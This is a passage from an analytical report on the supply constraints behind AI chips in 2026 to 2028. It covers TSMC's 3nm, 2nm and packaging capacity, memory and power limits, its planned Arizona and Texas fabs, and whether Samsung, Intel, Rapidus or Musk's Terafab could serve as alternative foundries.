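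CoWoS capacity has grown quickly. *TSMC at the center of the AI boom*, a December 2025 newsletter article by longyield, cited a projection by the consultancy Deloitte that capacity would double from about 35,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 70,000 by the end of 2025. TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging has also grown. It was about 8% of the company's total in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and in January TSMC expected a share in the low teens for 2026. That is about $7 billion in 2024, $12 billion in 2025 and, if the 2026 share is 12% or 13%, $21 billion to $23 billion in 2026, which would be about triple the 2024 figure.

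It was not enough, and in July Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about Intel's competing packaging technology, which he welcomed because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. That makes sense only if some customers could have used more wafers but had no way to package them. Wei had a reason to play down the threat from Intel, but he could have done that without saying that TSMC was holding its customers back. The remark is good evidence that packaging was what limited at least some AI companies in mid-2026.

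Larger packages add to the pressure on packaging capacity. The industry measures them in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 858 mm². According to AlphaSense, TSMC now makes five-reticle packages and is developing nine- and 14-reticle versions. A 14-reticle package needs 2.8 times the interposer area of a five-reticle one, so each wafer yields fewer packages. Each package holds more chips, so total computing power need not fall as much, but large rectangles waste more of a round wafer. TSMC is therefore developing a process called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels. In July, Wei said the CoPoS pilot line needed about another year to mature.

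Testing equipment is also in short supply, because some newer products need more of it. But packaging should be easier to expand than N3. TSMC sets aside 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget for packaging, testing, masks and other items combined, far less than for advanced processes. It can also send some of this work to other companies, while no other company can run its N3 process. By October it had signed an agreement with the American foundry GlobalFoundries as part of its plans for packaging and testing.

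### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips joined by vertical connections. Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. SK hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already booked its entire memory output for 2026. This claim is similar to the one about 2nm, but it came from the manufacturer itself.

HBM takes more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and computers. On the April call, Wei said higher memory prices had slightly weakened demand for cheaper phones and PCs, while expensive phones were still doing well. In October, TSMC was still warning that rising component prices were hurting price-sensitive products. 2nm chips go into the expensive phones, so the memory shortage has probably freed few 2nm wafers so far. It would free more if demand for those phones also weakened.

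The 86% gross margin that Wei envied in July shows that memory is very scarce, but not that it is scarcer than TSMC's wafers or packaging, because TSMC has chosen to charge less than it could. A shortage of TSMC's N3 wafers could also hold back memory as well as accelerators. Each HBM stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that controls it, and in April TSMC listed these dies among the products that use N3.

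### Power

In January, Wei said "the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption", adding "Not yet." He based this partly on what a cloud company had told him, which was that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier and that its problem was getting enough chips from TSMC. A buyer has an obvious reason to tell its supplier that, but TSMC had also made its own checks.

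Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had given a different account in an interview about ten weeks earlier. He said his problem was a lack of powered buildings, and that he might have chips in storage that he could not plug in. Both men could be right, since Microsoft may have been short of buildings while other companies were short of chips. But Nadella's remark shows that power was already what limited one of the largest buyers.

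By autumn, investors were also worrying about limits other than wafer supply. On the October results call, the Citigroup analyst Laura Chen asked how TSMC accounted for limits on data-centre power, financing, high-bandwidth memory, packaging, network lasers and ABF, an insulating film used in chip substrates. TSMC said its inspections of American data centres had produced good results so far.

Sites planned for 2028 may still be waiting for a grid connection. In 2024 the utility that serves most of Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, warned that big new sites might wait up to seven years for one. Developers can install their own gas turbines, but those also have long waiting lists.

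Accelerators made from relatively few wafers need a lot of power. Suppose each accelerator, with its share of the servers, networks and cooling, uses 3 kilowatts. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would then run about 333,000 accelerators, whose main chips would take about 17,000 wafers. A tenth of the 2nm wafers in the illustrative capacity table for 2028 would be enough for 16 gigawatts of new data centres, not counting accelerators made on N3.

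### Which constraint binds in each year

| Input | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3nm wafers | Binding for many companies | Probably binding | Easing as new fabs ramp up |
| 2nm wafers | Not binding for most accelerators | Binding for a few, with indirect effects on others | Binding for some of the newest |
| Packaging | Binding for at least some companies | Short, but easier to expand | Probably easing |
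| Memory | Very scarce | Probably still scarce | Uncertain |
| Power | Binding in some places | Binding in more places | Could be the main limit |

The entries for 2026 are the best supported. In April, JPMorgan's Hariharan said TSMC's customers still named wafers as their biggest constraint, and in July Wei stressed packaging. In September, Chen reported that 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS were all in short supply. 3nm wafers and packaging were probably close to equally scarce, so relieving either shortage alone would have helped only until the other limited output.

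N3 is the most likely limit for 2027, because its new fabs will have only just started, while TSMC can expand packaging faster and share that work. The limit for 2028 is much less certain. Wafer supply should be growing quickly by then, and companies needing a new grid connection for that year would often have had to apply before the Korea Herald's story appeared.

### How a full 2nm line affects AI computing power by 2028

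Most of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2028 will probably come from 3nm and 4nm chips, because nearly all the accelerators sold through 2027 use those processes. 2nm wafers started in 2028 will also take a long time to become working accelerators, because they spend months in the fab and the chips must then be packaged, tested and assembled into servers. In the illustrative table, 56% of the 2028 wafers start in the second half of the year, and most of the accelerators made from them would not be running until 2029.

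A sold-out 2nm line therefore does not cap AI computing power in 2028. It could lower the total somewhat by keeping phone chips on N3 or limiting the supply of CPUs. Its effect on accelerators should grow during that year, when Feynman is due and more of the cloud companies' own chips use 2nm.

If power becomes the main limit, 2nm capacity will matter for its energy savings instead. N2 uses 25% to 30% less power than N3E, so a fixed supply of electricity could run 33% to 43% more of the same logic. The gain for a whole data centre would be smaller because memory, networks and cooling also use power. Still, a company with a large 2nm allocation could get more computing from the same grid connection than a competitor that had to stay on N3.

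## The Arizona fab said to be allocated before it was built

The Korea Herald also claimed that a planned TSMC fab in Arizona was nearly fully allocated before construction. The fab was almost certainly P4, the fourth phase of Fab 21 in Phoenix, which was the next to be built because TSMC had started building the third in April 2025.

### The six phases

The table covers the six chip fabs that TSMC had planned before July 2026, when it announced more.

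| Phase | Process | March 2026 | December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | N4 (4nm) | Producing | Producing | Since the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| P2 | N3 | Building complete | Tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| P3 | N2 and A16 | Under construction | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| P4 | N2 and A16 | Awaiting permits or in early groundwork | Early site work | No date announced |
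| P5 | Beyond A16, probably A14 | Planned | Ground broken on 4 December | No date announced |
| P6 | Beyond A16 | Planned | Planned | No date announced |

Most of these entries come from TSMC's results calls, and the processes for P4 to P6 come from its 2025 statements. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the December status of P1, P2, P3 and P5. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC would start installing tools in P3 in September 2027.

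TSMC has changed its plans for P2 several times. In 2022 it expected production there in 2026, but it later postponed this to 2028. In January 2026 it brought the date forward to the second half of 2027, citing strong demand, and in October it narrowed this to the third quarter. In 2024 TSMC said P2 would make both 2nm and 3nm chips, but it now describes P2 only as a 3nm fab. A customer who had counted on 2nm wafers from P2 would now have to wait for P3.

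### Whether P4 was unbuilt, and where 2030 came from

On 15 January 2026, TSMC told analysts that it was applying for permits to begin building P4 and its first Arizona packaging plant. Manufacturing Dive's report on TSMC's April results still described the permits as pending, but it may have been repeating the January statement. On 22 April, TSMC executives told a conference in California that initial work on P4 had started, according to a Reuters report cited in Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). So the Korea Herald's statement that construction had not begun was either correct on 30 March or a few weeks out of date.

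The 2030 date probably came from the press or its sources, since TSMC has not announced when P4 will start production and its end-of-decade target is for P3. In TrendForce's summary of the Taiwanese reports, 2030 appears only in a forecast of how much advanced capacity Taiwan and the United States would each have.

The estimate is still reasonable. If TSMC keeps to its schedule, P3 will have taken 29 months from groundbreaking to the first tools, and P2 should take about nine months from the first tools to volume production. At the same pace, P4 would start production in mid-2029. TSMC's recent application for a fab in Texas allows about four years from the start of construction to commercial operation, which would put P4 in 2030. The Commercial Times's sources were more optimistic, saying that TSMC had cut its American building time from about three years for P1 to one and a half to two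 years.

### What a customer can reserve four years ahead

A firm order for wafers must specify a process, a delivery period, a quantity and a price. By March 2026, TSMC had named the processes for P4 but had not said when the fab would open, so a customer could hardly have fixed a quantity for any given year. TSMC's change of plan for P2 suggests that the processes for P4 could also change.

Most of the chips P4 will make had not been designed either. Wei said in January that a customer needs two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully, and another one to two years to ramp up an approved product. On that schedule, work on chips for 2030 would start between 2025 and 2027. A customer might have known in March 2026 that it would need a server processor or an AI chip in 2030, but probably not how large the chip would be or how well it would sell.

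By 2030, N2 and A16 will no longer be TSMC's newest processes. A14 is due to enter volume production in 2028, and two refinements of it, A13 and A12, in 2029. Apple will probably be using a newer process for its best phone chips by then. P4 could still have enough customers, because AI companies have tended to adopt new processes later than phone companies, as they did with 3nm.

TSMC could also decide to run A14 in P4. According to LSEG's transcript, customers had started taping out A14 designs by July 2026, but the first trial production was not due until 2027. Any customer who reserved A14 wafers in March 2026 would have done so before anyone knew the process's yield or final price.

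"Allocated" therefore most plausibly means that large customers had told TSMC they would want American-made wafers around 2030, and that TSMC had matched P4's expected output to those requests in its long-range plan. Such requests would be a good reason to build the fab, but they would not oblige the customers to buy the wafers.

A few customers could fill a fab of this kind. GeekRadar relayed Apple's statement that P1 is producing more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. If each chip measured 100 mm² and 90% of them worked, Apple would need about 14,500 wafers a month. TSMC's original plan for P1, in 2020, was for 20,000 a month. Many of Apple's chips are smaller, so its real share could be much lower, but this estimate makes early interest in P4 easy to believe.

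The best public evidence of a customer's plans came in December, when AMD said it intended to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors on TSMC's 2nm process in Phoenix and to use A14 there for later products. AMD gave no dates or quantities. The EPYC plan is better evidence of demand for P3 than for P4, because P3 will be the first Phoenix fab to run 2nm. AMD is already selling sixth-generation EPYC processors, which suggests that it sees the Arizona fabs partly as a second source for established chips.

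### One building or a share of output

TSMC's customers buy wafers made on a particular process, which the company can often supply from more than one fab, as it does with N2 in Taiwan. Before a customer takes wafers from a new fab, it has to check that its chips work as well when made there. After that, TSMC can move orders between the approved sites. A customer that cares where its wafers are made would normally ask for a certain share to come from the United States, and would have little reason to insist on P4 over P3.

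TSMC also describes its plan as a share, saying that about 30% of its capacity for 2nm and more advanced processes will be in Arizona once the site is complete. For a rough estimate of one fab's share, suppose Taiwan's 2nm capacity stays at 289,000 wafers a month, the illustrative figure used earlier for the end of 2028, and makes up the other 70%. Arizona would then have about 124,000 wafers a month. If P3 to P6 were all the same size, each would make about 31,000, or 7.5% of TSMC's total for these processes.

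On those numbers, Arizona would be full if customers together wanted 30% of their most advanced wafers from the United States. P4 would then be full even if no customer had reserved any part of it. The evidence fits this explanation better than it fits reservations for P4 specifically. The reservations reported in Taiwan were for a class of process, AMD named Phoenix but no fab, and TSMC talks about demand from its "leading US customers" for the whole site.

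TSMC also told analysts in April that it does not "play favorites" among its customers. Allocating a whole fab to four of them would be hard to reconcile with that statement, although TSMC could respond that those four had asked first.

The date of the planned split is less certain than its size. When Hariharan of JPMorgan asked in January how soon Arizona could reach 20% or 30%, Wei said TSMC was speeding up but did not give a year. According to TrendForce, the 2030 date in the Economic Daily News's 70-to-30 forecast came from institutional investors. TSMC had published the share without a date, and the investors or the newspaper seem to have added one.

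2030 looks too early for the American share to reach 30%. If P3 and P4 were the only Arizona fabs running 2nm or better by the end of that year, the share would be about 18% on the same assumptions. Adding P5 at full output would raise it to 24%. Taiwan's capacity will probably keep growing after 2028, which would lower both figures. To reach 30% by the end of 2030, TSMC would have to make its Arizona fabs larger than assumed here or build them much faster.

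### Why customers want American wafers

TSMC makes all its N2 wafers in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which has frequent earthquakes. A blockade or a major earthquake could cut off the supply of the most advanced chips for months. TSMC says that its customers "value some geographic flexibility".

Arizona gives customers only partial protection. Their older chips could have an American source, but their newest chips will still depend on Taiwan. TSMC starts each new process there because its production engineers need to work closely with its researchers. It began volume production of 3nm in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before the date planned for Arizona. If P3 starts N2 production in 2029 or 2030, the gap for that process will be four to five years.

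Packaging is another weak point. Phoenix Business Journal reported that TSMC plans to offer CoWoS packaging in Phoenix by 2029. Until American plants can do this work in large volumes, many AI chips made in Arizona will have to cross the Pacific for packaging.

Tariffs give TSMC and its customers a more immediate reason to support the site, because building a fab in America can bring exemptions before the fab makes any chips. Under the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building chip capacity in America can import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of any semiconductor tariffs imposed on national-security grounds. Once the fab is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. If TSMC were building a fab for 30,000 wafers a month, its allowance would be equivalent to 75,000 a month during construction and 45,000 afterwards.

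The American government has also pressed for more domestic production and funded some of it with grants. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents TSMC's latest commitment as a result of the trade deal. TSMC attributed the same commitment mainly to demand from American customers. Both explanations are probably partly true, though the government had a reason to claim credit and TSMC to show investors that it was building for customers rather than for politicians. If some of the demand depends on tariffs, a change of policy could weaken it before P4 opens.

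### What American production costs

In July 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. She was speaking about the 4nm process in P1, and TSMC has not published its prices for 2nm wafers from Phoenix. The same range would add between $1,500 and $6,000 to the price of a $30,000 wafer.

AI companies can afford the premium for American wafers more easily than phone companies can. In the earlier example of a wafer that produces 19 AI processors selling for $30,000 each, the premium would add $79 to $316 to each processor, or about 1% of the price at most. On a wafer with 512 working phone chips at $200 each, it would add $3 to $12 per chip, or up to 6% of the price. Apple still has other reasons to buy American wafers, including its public commitments to American manufacturing.

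TSMC pays part of the extra cost itself. In January it expected its newer overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points in their early years and by three to four points later. By October it had lowered its estimate for 2026 to nearly two points because of cost savings and its larger overall size, according to 张. It still expected three to four points over the next several years, as more American fabs start up. TSMC's growth forecast implies 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, so two points would be about $3.5 billion. The estimate includes fabs in Japan and Germany, so Arizona accounts for only part of it.

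Construction and labour are more expensive in the United States, and one working fab has to carry costs that a large Taiwanese site spreads over many. TSMC expects a bigger cluster to help. Faulty chips do not seem to be the main reason for the cost, since Wei said in January that Arizona's defect density was almost equal to Taiwan's. In April, when an analyst from Arete Research asked how confident he was that Arizona's economics would match Taiwan's, Wei said he expected to improve the cost structure but did not say it would match.

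### The further $100 billion

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown more than twentyfold since 2020.

| Announced | Total | Plan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | The same, plus at least four more fabs and packaging plants |

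TSMC's page about the Arizona site describes the plants announced in July only as "several more" fabs for 2nm and below, along with packaging plants. The Department of Commerce counted four new facilities, bringing the total to 12. On the July results call, Wei said there would "probably" be four or more, and confirmed that this included packaging plants. If TSMC builds only four, the extra $100 billion will therefore pay for fewer than four chip fabs.

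Two analysts asked Wei when TSMC would spend the money. He told both that the timing would depend on the market, and said the company had a plan but no firm schedule (LSEG). The total is more than four times TSMC's worldwide investment budget for 2026, and the company is also building 13 plants in Taiwan. Much of the American spending will therefore probably come after 2030.

TSMC can also slow construction if demand weakens, at least until it has ordered the tools, which makes it even harder to treat a reservation in a future Arizona fab as a sale.

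TSMC broke ground on P5, a fab it had planned since 2025, on 4 December 2026. At the ceremony, President Trump said that the investment had reached $365 billion. GeekRadar reported that the company told Reuters the total was still $265 billion.

### Texas

TSMC may also build outside Arizona. In October, Wei said publicly for the first time that the company was assessing other American sites, including Texas, and had sent a team there. It was separately discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk's companies.

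On 23 November, TSMC's Arizona subsidiary applied for tax relief on a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, Texas, that would make chips at 2nm or below. According to Newtalk's *台積電德州設廠細節曝* (2026), construction would begin in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031. About $14 billion of the budget is for machinery, most of which TSMC would buy in 2030 (Downing, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, 2026). The site covers more than 3,200 acres and could hold several fabs, but the application is for only one.

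TSMC has not made a final decision. In its application, it says it is also considering more land in Arizona, where it already has staff, suppliers and infrastructure. Companies seeking tax relief have a reason to mention an alternative site, so this does not show how seriously TSMC is weighing the two. The state estimates that TSMC would save $354.1 million in school taxes, according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026). The Texas comptroller has recommended the application, but the governor and the school district must still approve it. KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026) gives 10 December as the date of the district's public hearing.

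## Whether customers can go elsewhere

The fourth claim in the Korea Herald's story was that Samsung is the only company besides TSMC that can make 2nm chips. Two days earlier, Asia Business Daily had made the narrower claim that TSMC and Samsung were the only foundries that could. The narrower claim was roughly right in March 2026, when Intel was using its comparable process, 18A, only for its own processors, and Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, had made only prototypes. In November Intel announced an outside customer for 18A, so even the narrower claim is now out of date.

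### What another process has to match

A company that can't get enough N2 wafers needs another foundry whose process has similar density, speed and power use, or its product will lose to those of competitors who stayed with TSMC. That foundry also needs a decent yield and enough free capacity.

TechInsights estimated in early 2025 that the densest form of N2 would fit 313 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's 2nm process. At those densities, the same logic would take up about a third more silicon on either competitor's process. The real difference is probably smaller, because fast processors use looser layouts and every chip contains parts that shrink less. TechInsights expected 18A to be the fastest of the three. Samsung reports modest gains for its first 2nm process, with 5% more speed or 8% better power efficiency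 than its previous 3nm process.

Design tools also affect whether a customer can switch foundries. A foundry gives customers a kit of files that describe its transistors and design rules. Customers also license ready-made blocks, such as memory and network connections, which suppliers must rebuild and test for each process. Suppliers usually start with TSMC because it has the most customers, and a missing block can delay a chip at another foundry by months.

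| Process | Volume production | Monthly capacity | Outside customers by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | Since late 2025 | About 100,000 wafers by the end of 2026 | Many, including AMD and MediaTek |
| Samsung 2nm | Since late 2025 | About 21,000 by the end of 2026 | Tesla, with several others in talks |
| Intel 18A | Since 2025 | Up to 40,000 at its main fab | One, unnamed |
| Rapidus 2nm | Planned for 2027 | Pilot line only | None in volume production |

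The Samsung capacity figure is a 2025 forecast by Counterpoint Research, and the other figures are the estimates used earlier. If demand for 2nm exceeded TSMC's supply by 30% to 50%, as analysts assumed in July for its advanced processes in general, customers would be short 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. Samsung's entire 2nm capacity would not cover that shortfall, and Samsung needs part of it for its own phone processors.

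### How far to trust Samsung's 60% yield

In March, Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung's 2nm yield had recently passed 60%, which it described as the usual threshold for stable mass production. Benzinga's "around 60%" probably came from the same round of Korean reports. Neither outlet said who measured the yield or on which chip, and Samsung does not publish its yields. The chip was most likely the Exynos 2600, Samsung's own phone processor, which is much smaller than a large AI chip.

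Later reports suggest that Samsung's 2nm yields remained a problem. In August, *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) still described yield as an obstacle. In September, *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* (Wang, 2026) reported that the two companies had not settled price, yield or process improvements for a top phone processor.

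Samsung's foundry head, Han Jin-man, also gave employees a less flattering account than the newspapers had. *Samsung's Han Jin-man Expects Foundry Turnaround by 2028, Vows to Recover Competitiveness* (Hong, 2026) reports that at a briefing on 12 June he listed immature technology among the reasons for the division's losses. He also discussed pay, and may have wanted to dampen hopes of higher pay. But he knows the actual yields, so his remark is better evidence than an unsourced percentage.

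### What Samsung's orders cover

Samsung's largest known 2nm order is a $16.5 billion contract, signed in July 2025, to make Tesla's AI6 processor until the end of 2033. That is about a third of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Press reports put the price of Samsung's 2nm wafers at around $20,000 each. If Tesla spent the whole sum on wafers at that price over seven years, it would buy about 10,000 a month. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called $16.5 billion a minimum, so the order could grow.

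Samsung plans to make Tesla's chips at its new plant in Taylor, Texas. Hong reported that the plant would begin initial operations at the end of 2026 and mass production in 2027. Samsung had sharply accelerated construction because of Tesla's order for AI6 and the earlier AI5, according to CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026). But Musk said in 2025 that both Samsung and TSMC would make AI5, and Wei told analysts in April that Tesla was still a TSMC customer.

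The report that customers had fully booked the first Taylor fab has the same weakness as the TSMC report. Munhwa Ilbo counted Broadcom among those customers in September. A month later, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) described Broadcom's 2nm orders as only potential.

Nvidia's order is for the LPU, a chip that runs trained AI models. The start-up Groq designed it, and Nvidia includes it in its own systems. Groq chose Samsung's 4nm process in 2023, before Nvidia licensed Groq's technology, so the order is probably not for 2nm wafers. The order is weak evidence that Nvidia would move a main processor to Samsung.

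Most of the other names are still at the stage of talks:

| Company | Chip | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Input/output chip for a future TPU | Talks, June 2026 |
| AMD | CPU for 2028 | Talks, June 2026 |
| Qualcomm | Top phone processor | Talks with price and yield unsettled, September 2026 |
| Amazon | Graviton 6 server CPU | Samsung competing for the order, November 2026 |
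| Google | Axion 3 server CPU | Samsung competing for the order, November 2026 |

The American site The Information reported on Google's TPU, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC만으론 부족했나…구글, 삼성전자 2나노 검토說*. The chip moves data in and out of the processor and does none of the main calculations. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks with AMD for 2028 CPU Production* covers the AMD talks. In *Samsung pode fabricar CPUs de 2 nm para Amazon e Google* (2026), TecStudio expected volume orders for the two server CPUs only from 2028. On 2 December, Lee (2026) still described Amazon and Google as considering Samsung, in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*.

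Headlines have sometimes presented these talks as orders. In June, TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) named Qualcomm as a new client in its headline. Three months later, Wang reported that Samsung and Qualcomm were still negotiating.

### What has changed since Samsung's profit forecast

In the same June briefing, Han told employees that the foundry business would struggle to make a profit even in 2027 but would probably make one in 2028. He also blamed a new bonus scheme, dependence on phone chips and low-priced contracts. Analysts expected Samsung's non-memory chip business to lose 2 trillion to 3 trillion won (roughly $1.3 billion to $2 billion) in 2026. Only four days before the briefing, *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (Farooqui, 2026) had reported hopes of a profit in the third quarter of 2026.

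Business has improved since then. In August, Wang reported that Samsung's foundry lines could be almost full in the second half of the year, after a long period of underuse. Farooqui (2026) reported in *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026* that by the end of September the foundry had "turned a corner" with significant new orders, although its revenue was still far below TSMC's. Han's forecast may prove too cautious, because fuller lines spread the cost of equipment over more wafers, but they don't affect the bonus costs or the old contracts.

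The recovery also makes Samsung less useful as a fallback, because customers can only move quickly to a foundry with spare capacity. Samsung may also be short of engineers. Wang (2026), in *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows*, reports that in July Samsung was considering outsourcing some of the physical design work on Google's input/output chip because 2nm demand was stretching its staff.

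### Intel's first outside customer

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced on 18 November that the company had "just signed the first customer" for 18A, but he did not name it (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, later said the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June, meaning that Intel was making early wafers to check that the process was stable. Intel has not disclosed the quantity or the start of volume production, so outsiders cannot judge what the deal is worth (박, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*).

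Intel had announced 18A plans with Microsoft in February 2024 and with Amazon in September 2024. If the November contract was the first, those plans had apparently not become firm production orders, which is a good reason to treat the current reports of interest in Samsung and Intel with caution.

Intel may also have few wafers to spare. James (2026) reports in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Outside customers have to share the 18A lines with Intel's own processors, whose supply Intel has strong reason to protect.

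Intel's next process, 14A, has attracted more attention. The eight companies named in TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) were all reportedly evaluating it in September. Evaluating a process can mean little more than studying the design kit and making test chips, and large companies often do this with several foundries. Intel warned investors in July 2025 that it might abandon 14A if it found no major outside customer. Even if it goes ahead, 14A will come too late to supply many wafers by the end of 2028.

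### Rapidus

Rapidus was founded in 2022 with money from the Japanese government and companies including Toyota and Sony. It is developing its 2nm process from IBM's research. Its pilot line in Hokkaido produced working transistors in July 2025, and it plans to begin mass production in 2027. If its ramp takes one to two years, which Wei says is normal for a new fab, Rapidus would reach full output in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It has never made chips in volume, so delays are likely. It plans to offer small batches with fast delivery, which would suit a start-up with a specialised chip better than a company the size of Apple.

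### Why a second-best slot can be worth having

A customer that can't get enough TSMC wafers has to choose between using Samsung and selling fewer products, so Samsung can win orders without being as good as TSMC. Samsung may also be competitive on cost for small chips. A $20,000 Samsung wafer with 640 phone chips and a 60% yield produces working chips at $52 each, while a $30,000 TSMC wafer with the same number of chips and an 80% yield produces them at $59. If Samsung's lower density made the chip 20% larger, its cost would rise to about $63 at the same yield, still close to TSMC's.

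But for chips eight times the size, the random-fault estimate used earlier implies that a Samsung wafer would produce only one working chip, compared with 11 from a TSMC wafer. Actual yields would be better at both companies, but the gap helps explain why most of the chips in the Samsung talks are phone processors, CPUs and input/output chips. These are either small or chips that designers can split into small pieces.

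High prices could still make a poor yield acceptable. Suppose only 10% of the large AI chips on a Samsung wafer worked. The six good chips would make three of the $30,000 processors in the earlier example, which would bring in $90,000 from a $20,000 wafer. But each processor would need as much packaging and high-bandwidth memory as one made from TSMC chips. When packaging and memory are the scarcest inputs, a company gains little by using them in slower processors.

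Talking to Samsung or Intel can also help a customer bargain with TSMC. In April, Wei told a UBS analyst that TSMC planned capacity for its customers' demand, "not because of our competitor" (TSMC transcript). In July, he instead told Hariharan that "every time when we think about business, we consider the competition" (LSEG). Talks with a competitor may therefore encourage TSMC to build more, even if they never lead to an order.

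### Testing the "no shortcut" argument

Wei usually answers questions about competitors by saying there is "no shortcut". In July, he told analysts that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", a line he borrowed from a customer. He estimated that it takes about five years to go from learning a process to full production on it.

Switching foundries takes a long time because engineers have to redo the physical layout, replace the licensed blocks and test everything again. Five years is less convincing as a general rule, because several well-known switches took less time.

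| Company | Switch | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone processor from Samsung to TSMC | About four years from early talks in 2010 to launch in 2014 |
| Nvidia | Gaming processors from Samsung to TSMC | Two years between launches, 2020 to 2022 |
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 from Samsung to TSMC | Under six months between launches, December 2021 to May 2022 |
| Tesla | Samsung 2nm contract | About two years from signing in 2025 to planned production in 2027 |

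Switching foundries took longer than the gaps between launches suggest, since Nvidia and Qualcomm must have started on the TSMC versions before the Samsung ones went on sale. Both also knew TSMC well and were moving to a process that already worked. Tesla had used Samsung for earlier chips, and its new ones have yet to reach mass production. A company moving a demanding chip to a foundry it has never used, on a process with uncertain yields, would probably take longer.

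Apple's case is closest to Wei's description, because TSMC had to build new capacity for a very large customer. Wei's estimate seems to include that construction. In April he said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, or three to five years in total, not counting any delay in the design. A customer can skip much of that wait if the foundry already has free lines.

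A reasonable estimate for switching manufacturers is therefore about two years for an experienced customer with a production line ready, and up to five years for one that needs a new fab. If both had started in March 2026, the first would have chips in 2028 and the second by 2031. The 2028 dates reported for the AMD, Amazon and Google CPUs fit the faster case. Those dates leave little slack, because a company that started in early 2027 would not get its chips until 2029.

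In April, Hariharan asked whether TSMC was losing customers because of tight capacity. Wei didn't dispute this and said TSMC was working hard to meet demand. The time it takes to build a fab limits how quickly TSMC can win those customers back.

### Terafab

Another proposed way round the shortage is Terafab, a project by Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX to make their own chips for cars, humanoid robots and AI data centres in space. Intel announced in April that it would take part, and Bloomberg reported that the Terafab team had also asked Samsung for help, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*.

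Wei first responded by repeating that there are no shortcuts. By his figures, a fab begun in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031, even if its builder were as experienced as TSMC. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* suggested that the project might be a feint to push TSMC into expanding faster.

On 15 October, Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) describes this as the first public acknowledgement of the talks. Wei left open who would own the plant but insisted that TSMC would have to run it. The two sides had not reached an agreement.

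But Reuters had reported eight days earlier that Musk said his companies would build and operate Terafab themselves, though TSMC could sublet part of it. He also plans to modify standard chipmaking machines and build his own where they are too slow. People in the industry told 박 that foundries fear losing their manufacturing secrets to a customer that could become a competitor. Wei did not give that as his reason, but it would explain why he was firm about control while being flexible about ownership.

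If Musk accepted TSMC's condition, Terafab could save TSMC some of the time and money it needs for new buildings. Terafab would then add to TSMC's capacity, so customers looking for a different supplier would still have to choose between Samsung and Intel.
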